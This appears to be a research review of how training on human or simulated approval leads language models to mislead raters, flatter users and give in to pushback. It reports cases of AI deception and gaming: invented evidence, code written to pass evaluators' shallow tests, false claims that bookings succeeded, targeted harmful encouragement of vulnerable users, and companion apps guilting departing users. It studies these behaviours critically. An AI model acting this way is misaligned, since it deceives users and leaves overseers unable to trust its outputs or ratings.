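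Researchers could also borrow the design of *Erase or Hide?* and train an assistant on some tactics while testing it for others. They might fine-tune it on charity appeals that exploit guilt, then ask for ordinary sales letters and count the invented deadlines. Guilt appeals wouldn't teach the assistant to invent deadlines, so if these became more common, but didn't after training on honest charity appeals, the assistant must have learned the tactic earlier. Olmo 3's published checkpoints would let researchers repeat the test on the base model and each later checkpoint to find the stage at which the two tactics became linked.

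## Does training on human approval teach models to persuade their raters?

Training on human approval can teach models to persuade their raters, mainly when the raters have no good way to check an answer. A sound answer and a convincing mistake then earn the same reward, so training favours whatever makes an answer convincing. Several experiments have produced models that mislead their raters in this way. But in most of them the rater was another language model, and critics have found serious faults in the best-known experiment with human raters.

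### A rater who cannot check

The preference-training formula from the first section multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Truth affects the result only through the reward, and so only as far as the rater can tell whether the reply is true.

Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly half the time, and 10% of its answers, right and wrong alike, include an impressive argument full of specific figures. A rater who cannot check the figures scores these answers 1 point higher than the rest. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 54.6, which raises their share from 10% to 86%. The model is still right only half the time, but its ratings are much higher, so a developer who relies on them will think it has improved.

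The same training can also lower accuracy. A model with no true evidence for an answer has more reason to invent some, so suppose the impressive argument comes with 20% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then falls from 50% to 35%.

Even a little checking by raters can improve accuracy considerably, though. In the earlier case where right and wrong answers are equally impressive, giving every correct answer an extra 0.25 points raises accuracy to 73%, even though raters then pick the correct one of two otherwise similar answers just 56% of the time. The impressive figures still spread to 86% of answers, including 86% of the wrong ones. A model can therefore become more accurate overall but more misleading when it is wrong.

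### What raters have tended to like

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence about real raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described each pair of replies in Anthropic's human helpfulness comparisons with 23 features, then used logistic regression to estimate which features made people prefer a reply. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful replies.

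*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined these comparisons along with two newer collections, one of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. This time the analysis accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. Since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, the earlier result probably overstated how much raters like flattery.

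A weak preference also has a weak effect unless β, the weight of the KL penalty, is low. If raters chose the flattering reply 53% of the time, the share of flattering replies would rise from 2% to about 3% with β at 0.25, and to about 6% with β at 0.1.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether such training leads models to mislead people. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 531 example arguments. The model's task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They then used reinforcement learning, trying two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

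The second task was to write programs. A pilot study had found that people mostly check a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. All the rewards during training came from models or automatic tests, though both reward models had learned from human judgements.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the finished models' answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes to decide which answer to a question was right, but most people would need a quarter of an hour to read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Ten students with programming experience judged the models' programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

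| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models hardly became more correct. With the first reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

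After RLHF, the question-answering model invented statistics and picked out quotations that seemed to support its answer. It had also invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model kept to one line of argument, and its logical mistakes were harder to spot.

After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the model's attempt before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the full set.

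As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed all the tests. On 160 of the original 250 questions per task, these models became more correct, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. Their arguments about the passages were often unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, taught the models to be convincing.

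### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found that their copies of the question-answering model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

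If a model cannot know the answer, and its reward doesn't depend on the answer being right, it can increase its reward only by sounding right. This is the clearest case of the problem with the rater in the first example above.

Chandna and colleagues also reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With roughly the original set-up, reward again rose and accuracy did not. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 because it can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

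*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that the limited information is realistic because people with little time cannot check a long article either, and notes that popular training software commonly truncates texts. It also maintains that the deception was unintended. The original paper, however, mentioned neither the truncation nor the missing story, and presented its training as standard practice.

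The critics seem right that this experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would try to give the model the text it has to answer questions about. But the rerun does not refute the most worrying result. It measured accuracy and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. Accuracy and misleadingness can rise together, as the 56% example shows.

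The critics also did no new reinforcement learning on the programming task. The truncation affected roughly a third of the problems in that task, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. That could explain some of the unreadable programs, but it less clearly explains why they passed the evaluators' tests so often.

### Selling a television

Raters may also be unable to check an answer because its consequences come later. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the chat has not yet used the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated this with Llama 3.1 70B as both customer and rater. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but could see only the prices of three products. The assistants were smaller Llama models that could see a table of features, with some marked as unspecified. The researchers trained these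 assistants on 10,000 comparisons in which the rater judged the service before learning whether the product suited the customer.

The same team examined the resulting models in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The figures below show how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant's table said | Before this training | After it |
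|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the paper, "base" model means the model before this round of training, so the comparison doesn't start from pretraining.

The assistant had apparently not lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief about each feature from the probability it gave to an answer on a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is

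1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The Bullshit Index is 0 when a model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's description of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The index rose by 0.285 after training.

The team also counted four tactics that need not involve an outright lie. In the shopping conversations, it reported increases of 39.8% in empty rhetoric, 26.8% in weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say"), 55.6% in claims without evidence and 57.8% in paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with assistants in a hundred different roles, the increases were only about 8–10%.

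One customer asked for a television with an OLED display. Before the training, the assistant answered that two of the three listings didn't specify the panel type and that the third was not OLED. Afterwards, it said that the two unspecified ones could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", without explicitly claiming that they were OLED.

Another model labelled these tactics. Human labellers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18), so the exact rates are not very reliable. The table above is stronger evidence because it is much easier to judge whether an assistant made a false claim about a listed feature.

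*RLHS* also tested whether these assistants would fool people, not just Llama. Its 200 participants used either the assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after the simulated rater learned how the purchase turned out. At the end of the chat, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same, at 3.71. Participants regretted 64% of their decisions with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

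So people didn't notice that the first assistant was misleading them, but they also rated it hardly any higher for doing so. The pressure to mislead might have been much weaker if real customers, rather than Llama, had supplied the training ratings, although Liang and colleagues did not test this. Asking for ratings after the outcome is known or simulated seems a sensible remedy wherever a developer can do it.

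### Thumbs up from the vulnerable

Users who click a thumbs-up button are raters too, and an assistant usually has more information about them than about a paid annotator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the risks of training on this kind of feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B, already a safety-trained assistant, over several rounds on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Llama 3 8B also simulated the users, except in one setting that used GPT-4o-mini.

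In one task, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them to give in. The assistant behaved almost perfectly at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. Training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

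The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from the background information in its prompt and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else proper advice. At first, the background information hinted that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the result also held without such hints.

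The formula predicts this kind of targeting because it applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, good feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't prevent a harmful reply. Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Even if the assistant gave harmful encouragement to nine out of ten vulnerable users, only 1.8% of all its replies would be harmful, and a test whose prompts lacked the background that identifies these users might find none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

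Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When the researchers added ordinary safety data, making it up to three-quarters of the training data, the therapy assistant remained about as harmful but scored better on the standard tests. When they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making one, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

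The obvious weakness is that Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users would.

Something similar reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, although some of OpenAI's testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

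OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical about the evidence on paid annotators, accept that training on user feedback has created incentives to mislead people in deployed systems. (Carroll worked on both the critique and the simulated-user experiment.)

### What the winning messages had in common

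El and Zou trained Qwen on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The share of Qwen's campaign messages with populist rhetoric, such as talk of an assault on the constitution by the "radical progressive left", rose from 26.7% to about 30%. The largest change was in its social media posts about news stories, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. This increase came with the more elaborate of the two training methods, which also taught the model to predict what the audience would think of each message.

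The researchers also tested one of their models with people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before it was trained with simulated customers and one after, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the training also made the descriptions more persuasive to people.

False claims can explain very little of that gain. Training raised the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional misrepresentation had won over a participant who would otherwise have chosen the original model's pitch, that would account for only 0.3 of the 6.2 points by which the trained version's share of choices exceeded an even split. Most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as better writing or a better choice of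 which features to mention. Llama's social media posts also became more popular with the simulated audience while their disinformation rate fell. In these experiments, dishonesty looks more like a by-product of learning to appeal to an audience than the main way of doing it.

### Amplified from pretraining, or newly discovered?

These models already did much of this before training. When it was unspecified whether a product had a feature, the shopping assistant claimed that it did in 20.9% of conversations before training and 84.5% after, about a 21-fold increase in the odds. When the product definitely lacked the feature, the odds rose about 16-fold. Both increases are well below the factor of 54.6 in the example at the start of this section, so a moderate preference among raters would be enough to produce them, without the model having to invent a new tactic.

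The question-answering model had likewise made up evidence before RLHF, and got better at it during RLHF. It is less clear that it learned this from pretraining, because the researchers had already fine-tuned it on the 531 example arguments, which may have taught it to support an answer with evidence whether or not it had any. They started from a true base model but published no measurements of how that model argued, so it is impossible to tell whether the habit came from pretraining or from the example arguments.

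In the experiments with simulated users, the assistant could find higher-reward replies only by random sampling, so the first harmful replies must have been ones it already produced occasionally despite its safety training. Later rounds of training could build on those replies. Because repeated training acts like a lower β, a tactic could quickly go from rare to dominant.

Some of the results look more like tactics the models discovered during fine-tuning. The assistant singled out the right 2% of users even when nothing described them as gullible, so it must have learned from their feedback which details mattered. It could still have picked up the idea of targeting gullible people from books and news reports. The unreadable programs may be another discovery, since pretraining data contains plenty of unreadable code but presumably not much that people wrote to pass a hurried reviewer's tests.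 Even then, the model probably already knew how to write unreadable code and learned only a new use for it.

Researchers could learn more by sampling the base model, the fine-tuned model and the final model thousands of times on the same questions. If the base model already produces a tactic in one reply in a thousand, raters have amplified it. If the tactic first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the example replies are the more likely source. Very rare tactics would need another method, such as comparing the probability the base model assigns to misleading replies from the final model with the probability it assigns to honest replies of the same length and style. Because a base model assigns some probability to every possible reply, researchers could not sharply separate a rare old tactic from a new one.

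The relearning experiments lacked a control that would be useful here too, a model pretrained without sales copy or propaganda. If that model started inventing evidence as early as an ordinary model did under the same preference training, the raters' preferences would be enough to produce the tactic.

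## Is giving in to the user inherited from pretraining or added later?

Models inherit one form of giving in from pretraining and usually acquire another later. A base model's answers already shift towards a claim in its prompt, and they shift further when the claim comes from a professor than when it comes from a stranger who is usually wrong. Dropping a correct answer just because the user objects seems to develop mostly when a model trains on conversations, which some models do before post-training begins.

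Sycophancy, which can mean giving in to a user or flattering them, is the best-studied candidate for redirected persuasion. Researchers have measured it at every stage of training, which nobody has done for false scarcity or guilt trips. But when a model gives in, the user has changed the model's answer, and a model could give in often without ever pressuring or deceiving anyone. Sycophancy is therefore only indirect evidence about persuasion tactics, except when it takes the form of flattery.

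Deference means moving towards an answer that someone has stated. For example, a user asks which planet has the shortest day and adds that they think it's Saturn, and the model answers Saturn instead of the correct answer, Jupiter. Capitulation means dropping an answer after an objection, as when the model answers Jupiter but switches to Saturn after the user asks whether it is sure.

### Opinions, from 2022 to now

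In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for a view on politics, philosophy or language research. Large base models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results since then. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Another team found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more after instruction tuning.

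*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the Perez test on three small open models at each stage of training. The figures are the percentages of answers that agreed with the user, where 50% would mean the user's view made no difference.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
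| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Perez's team was right, at least for these three models, that base models agree with the user more often than chance, but later training added about 20 more points. Preference training contributed 7 of those points in Tülu 3, 2 in OLMo 3 and none in SmolLM3. The largest increase in OLMo 3 came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training ended.

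The 72% figure may also overstate how much base models defer to users. A text that opens with someone's political background usually goes on to express matching opinions, so a model that predicts the next words could be writing as the user rather than deferring to them.

### Pushed further, but changing less often

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the versions trained from it. The lineages were OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which shares Llama's base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was right, and read off the probability of each letter. They then calculated

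gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer), and

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

A gap of 1 means the model's own answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the suggested one. A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the most probable, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model and an assistant both answer five questions correctly, and a user then suggests a wrong answer to each question.

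| | Gaps on the five questions | Push | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Assistant | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3 | 1 of 5 |

(This assumes that no third option overtakes the other two.) The user's suggestion has almost twice as much effect on the assistant as on the base model, but the assistant changes its answer a third as often. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

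The real models followed this pattern. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by between 2 and 20, while accuracy usually rose by only a few points. The assistants changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestions pushed them no less strongly toward another answer. This resistance is also a drawback, because it applies equally when a user is correcting a wrong answer.

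Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim and how forcefully. They compared ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's claim and the same claim from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". In 196 of 200 comparisons across lineages and question sets, the sentence that had the larger effect on the base model also had the larger effect on the assistant trained from it. The main effect of post-training was to increase the differences between sources, though it hardly increased them in the Llama family.

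This is strong evidence that the ranking comes from pretraining, but credibility wasn't the only thing that influenced the models. A user who insisted on an answer moved them more than a professor who merely stated one, though insisting adds no evidence. Mentioning a letter without claiming it was correct had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. The base models gave the unreliable stranger's claim about as much weight as a mere mention, and only post-trained models gave it slightly less. Larger models gave more weight to the professor relative to the user, even before post-training.

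Some of this deference is reasonable, because a specialist's opinion is evidence. It counts as sycophancy only when the model has no good reason to change its answer, as with the insistent user. A model that has learned whose opinions are treated as authoritative also has part of what it needs to write an appeal to authority. But the experiment measured how such appeals affect the model, and a model could be easily swayed by a professor's name without ever using one to persuade others.

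### "Are you sure?"

To test capitulation, Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths, from the smallest gap to the largest. They could test only three base models this way, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

The base models mostly kept their answers. With answers grouped into fifths by how firmly the model held them, the base models gave up at most 20% of each fifth, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its least firm fifth. They gave up almost none of their firmest fifth. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more answers than its base model at each level of firmness, except that Mistral's assistant gave up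 no more than its base model on the firmest fifth.

Objections that named another answer were even more effective. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong, post-trained models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12–52% of their answers. In conversation, OLMo-2's post-trained versions changed all of the answers they were most confident in. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should be less likely to switch when it is nearly certain. Qwen2.5's assistant changed nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones, so post-training doesn't have to produce blanket compliance.

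### A jump before post-training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much larger collection of 741 checkpoints in 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They reached a different conclusion, finding that both deference and capitulation were present before post-training in most lineages.

The researchers used short first-person stories, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The model had to judge whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the model's first answer themselves, using "wrong" in one run of each story and "acceptable" in another. The user then gave an opinion, objected without naming a verdict, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The model then gave a second verdict.

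The neutral remark is an important control because models also change their answers when nobody objects. Huang and Cai measure capitulation as

probability of abandoning the planted answer after an objection − probability of abandoning it after the neutral remark.

For deference, they keep the planted answer fixed and compare what happens when the user states one verdict or the other.

In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, the stage in which the developers introduced instruction data. This score is the share of planted answers the model abandoned after an opposing opinion minus the share it abandoned after a neutral remark. Before midtraining, the model abandoned 46% after the neutral remark, which implies about 70% after an opposing opinion. After 2,000 steps, it abandoned about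 91% after an opposing opinion, which implies about 32% after the neutral remark. Roughly 21 points of the 35-point rise therefore came from giving in to opposing opinions more often, and the other 14 from abandoning fewer answers after the neutral remark.

Over the same steps, the model's behavior in conversation changed, but its deference to an opinion placed in the original question barely did. This difference fits the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw.

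Instruction data can't explain capitulation in every lineage. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its earliest available checkpoint. Apertus 8B had some instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its capitulation stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others.

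### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is that Huang and Cai planted the model's answers, while Yao and colleagues counted only answers that the model had given itself and got right. Huang and Cai planted both verdicts, so in one of the two runs the model started from an answer it might never have chosen. A model that would more likely have answered "wrong" on its own could abandon a planted "acceptable" with very little encouragement. The neutral remark corrects for some of this, but a user's opinion may still move a model off an answer it would not have given itself.

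The studies also worded the user's pushback differently. The jump to 0.59 came when the user gave an opinion that named the opposite verdict, which both objects to the model's answer and supplies a claim to defer to. Base models in the other study could also give way when the user named an alternative, and Llama's did so about half the time. When the objection named no verdict, OLMo-3's capitulation rose later in midtraining and by less, from −0.03 to 0.17. Asking "Are you sure?" had almost the same effect on OLMo-3 as the neutral remark.

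When a question has only two possible answers, even a bare objection implies the other one, because rejecting "wrong" leaves only "acceptable". Yao and colleagues mostly used questions with four options. Their base models reliably kept their answers on every set except the one made up of two-option questions.

Base models also differ in their training data. OLMo-3's base model had instruction data in its midtraining. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have not published the pretraining data for the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test for capitulation, so nobody outside those companies can check how much conversation the data contains, or whether that explains why Qwen2.5's base model was the least steady.

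The two studies agree more on factual questions. Huang and Cai repeated their test with true and false claims on models including Llama-3.1 8B, which both teams examined. The base model scored only 0.06 or 0.13 for capitulating to an opposing opinion, depending on the format of the conversation. All three assistants trained from it scored higher in both formats, with Meta's own at 0.22 and 0.37.

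In the 70-billion-parameter version, though, assistants gave in on factual claims less than the base model in five of six comparisons. The claim that post-training introduces this behavior therefore holds reasonably well for small models answering factual questions. It is much less certain for large models, and probably wrong for models whose base version had already learned from a lot of conversation.

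### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can give in equally often but on different questions. Meta's assistant and Hermes-3, an assistant from another developer, both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base model. With the peanut story and one planted verdict, an opposing opinion raised the probability that Hermes-3 would change its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised it only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

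Huang and Cai tested where these patterns come from by predicting, story by story, how much a released model would yield. They started from a prediction based on which answers an earlier checkpoint abandoned without any pressure. They then added that checkpoint's response to pressure and measured how much of the remaining error this removed. For Tülu-3 8B's response to opposing opinions, the results were:

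| Source of the prediction | Remaining error removed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base model | 3% |
| Tülu-3 after SFT | 44% |
| Tülu-3 after preference training | 85% |
| Best other assistant from the same base model | 19% |

The median for base models across 29 lineages was also 3%, so the pattern of yielding forms mostly in post-training. The exceptions were models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning, where the base model sometimes predicted most of the pattern.

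The 3% figure leaves out one contribution from pretraining. At some pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Tülu-3's base model, which answers the model abandoned without pressure explained 30–45% of the variation in how the released model responded to pressure. Pretraining therefore has some influence on where an assistant is unsure, while post-training largely determines how it responds to a user who exploits that uncertainty.

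Developers could use this to test a model before release. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of stories on which Tülu-3 70B gave in most. A list based on the model's own preference-trained checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on another assistant from the same base model and 20% for guessing.

### The heads that carry an opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for deference, focusing on attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They gave the assistant version of Llama-3.1 8B science questions that it answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user stated a wrong answer. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the user's answer, and measured how far this restored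 the correct answer, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery).

A small group of attention heads in the first half of the network carried the user's opinion. Later heads retrieved an answer, and the opinion caused them to retrieve the wrong one. Replacing the output of four opinion heads cut the share of wrong answers that agreed with the user on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. The method uses values that the network produces naturally, so it avoids the main weakness of steering experiments with persona vectors.

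Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element, so the heads were not just copying a letter. But when the user only asked whether the model was sure, mostly different heads mattered, and only four of the ten strongest were the same. Several of these heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Deference and capitulation thus seem to be partly separate inside the network as well as in behaviour.

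Chen and colleagues then repeated the deference experiment on Llama's base model. Seven of its ten strongest opinion heads were also among the assistant's ten strongest. The assistant's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, so post-training had amplified a mechanism that already existed. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed, at 0.118 and 0.117.

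The doubling probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked the ten heads for their strong effects in the assistant. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the assistant than in the base model. Stronger heads also don't necessarily make the model more deferential. Yao and colleagues found that user suggestions influenced Llama's assistant about as much as its base model, which is possible if these heads now account for a larger share of the same overall effect. Chen and colleagues didn't look for the capitulation heads in the base model, so it is unclear whether post-training created those heads or also built on something already there.

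### SFT, preference training and the missing rater

Yang and colleagues found little support in their three open models for the usual explanation of sycophancy, which is that raters like agreement and preference training gives them more of it, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. Across nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after SFT was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

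The 92% figure slightly overstates how much of Tülu 3's later sycophancy was already present after SFT, because a model that ignored the user would still score 50% on the opinion test. Measured from that 50% baseline, the share is 83%.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo-3 7B. They challenged its correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 objections. It gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Yang's capitulation test, the same step raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used a series of rebuttals that built up to explanations and citations. The rate was already high before preference training, so it had less room to rise.

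Yang et al., Blank et al. and Yao et al. all found that during preference training, capitulation fell in Tülu-3 but rose in the OLMo models they tested. So whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on the data.

Blank and colleagues traced OLMo-3's rise in giving in to how its developers had made about half of the preference pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, generated the preferred replies, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, generated the rejected ones. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Almost none of the pairs involved a user correcting the assistant, and the researchers found no example of the assistant wrongly backing down. But DPO trains a model toward whatever is more typical of the source of the preferred replies than of the source of the rejected ones, so OLMo-3 learned the large model's tendency to give in along with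 its better writing. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

No rater had compared the replies in those pairs, so raters' preference for agreement can't be the cause. In this case, sycophancy passed from one assistant to another through text that didn't display it. This is a problem for the simple version of redirection, in which a model learns to please the people who score it. It also means that filtering out replies that look sycophantic may not prevent sycophancy.

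Yang and colleagues also tested the models' advice at every stage, which is the closest these studies come to measuring flattery. They measured how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The average score was 41–53% in the base models and 75–84% after SFT, and preference training then changed it by at most 4 points. Accepting premises was already common in the base models, while validation and indirectness jumped with SFT. Some of that jump comes from the model learning to address a user, and comforting someone is often the right response. Still, these results suggest that an assistant learns much of its warmth, which may make people easier to persuade, by imitating example replies.

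OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 learned to imitate example replies, and other companies' assistants wrote a sizable share of them. Those assistants had already been through preference training, so raters may have shaped the examples even though they never scored a reply from these three models.

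## Do released assistants manipulate people without being asked?

Released assistants sometimes manipulate people without being asked, though serious cases seem rare in ordinary use. A classifier run on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. In most of these, Claude had agreed with a doubtful belief the user already held. Rates are much higher in companion apps and in tests with prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, but those figures also depend on the product or the prompt.

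### Instructions, goals and habits

Suppose the company selling the online investing course puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot falsely tells a visitor that only seven places remain. The company may have written that claim into the chatbot's instructions. It may have told the chatbot only to sign up as many people as possible, and the chatbot made up the shortage to do so. Or it may have asked only for accurate answers, and the chatbot made up the shortage anyway because of a tendency learned in training.

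The visitor reads the same sentence in each case, but we learn something different about training from each. If the operator wrote the lie, the model merely followed instructions. If the model lied to get more sign-ups, it can still use the tactic, and training didn't prevent it from doing so under that pressure. Only a lie with no instruction or goal behind it is direct evidence that the finished model has a manipulative habit.

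Researchers could separate these sources by repeating a conversation without the operator's instructions, and then without the goal. But much of the evidence comes from finished products whose instructions are secret.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user wants to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, 200 times per app. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real users took part. Two of the researchers labelled the replies.

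In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the character grabbing the user by the arm.

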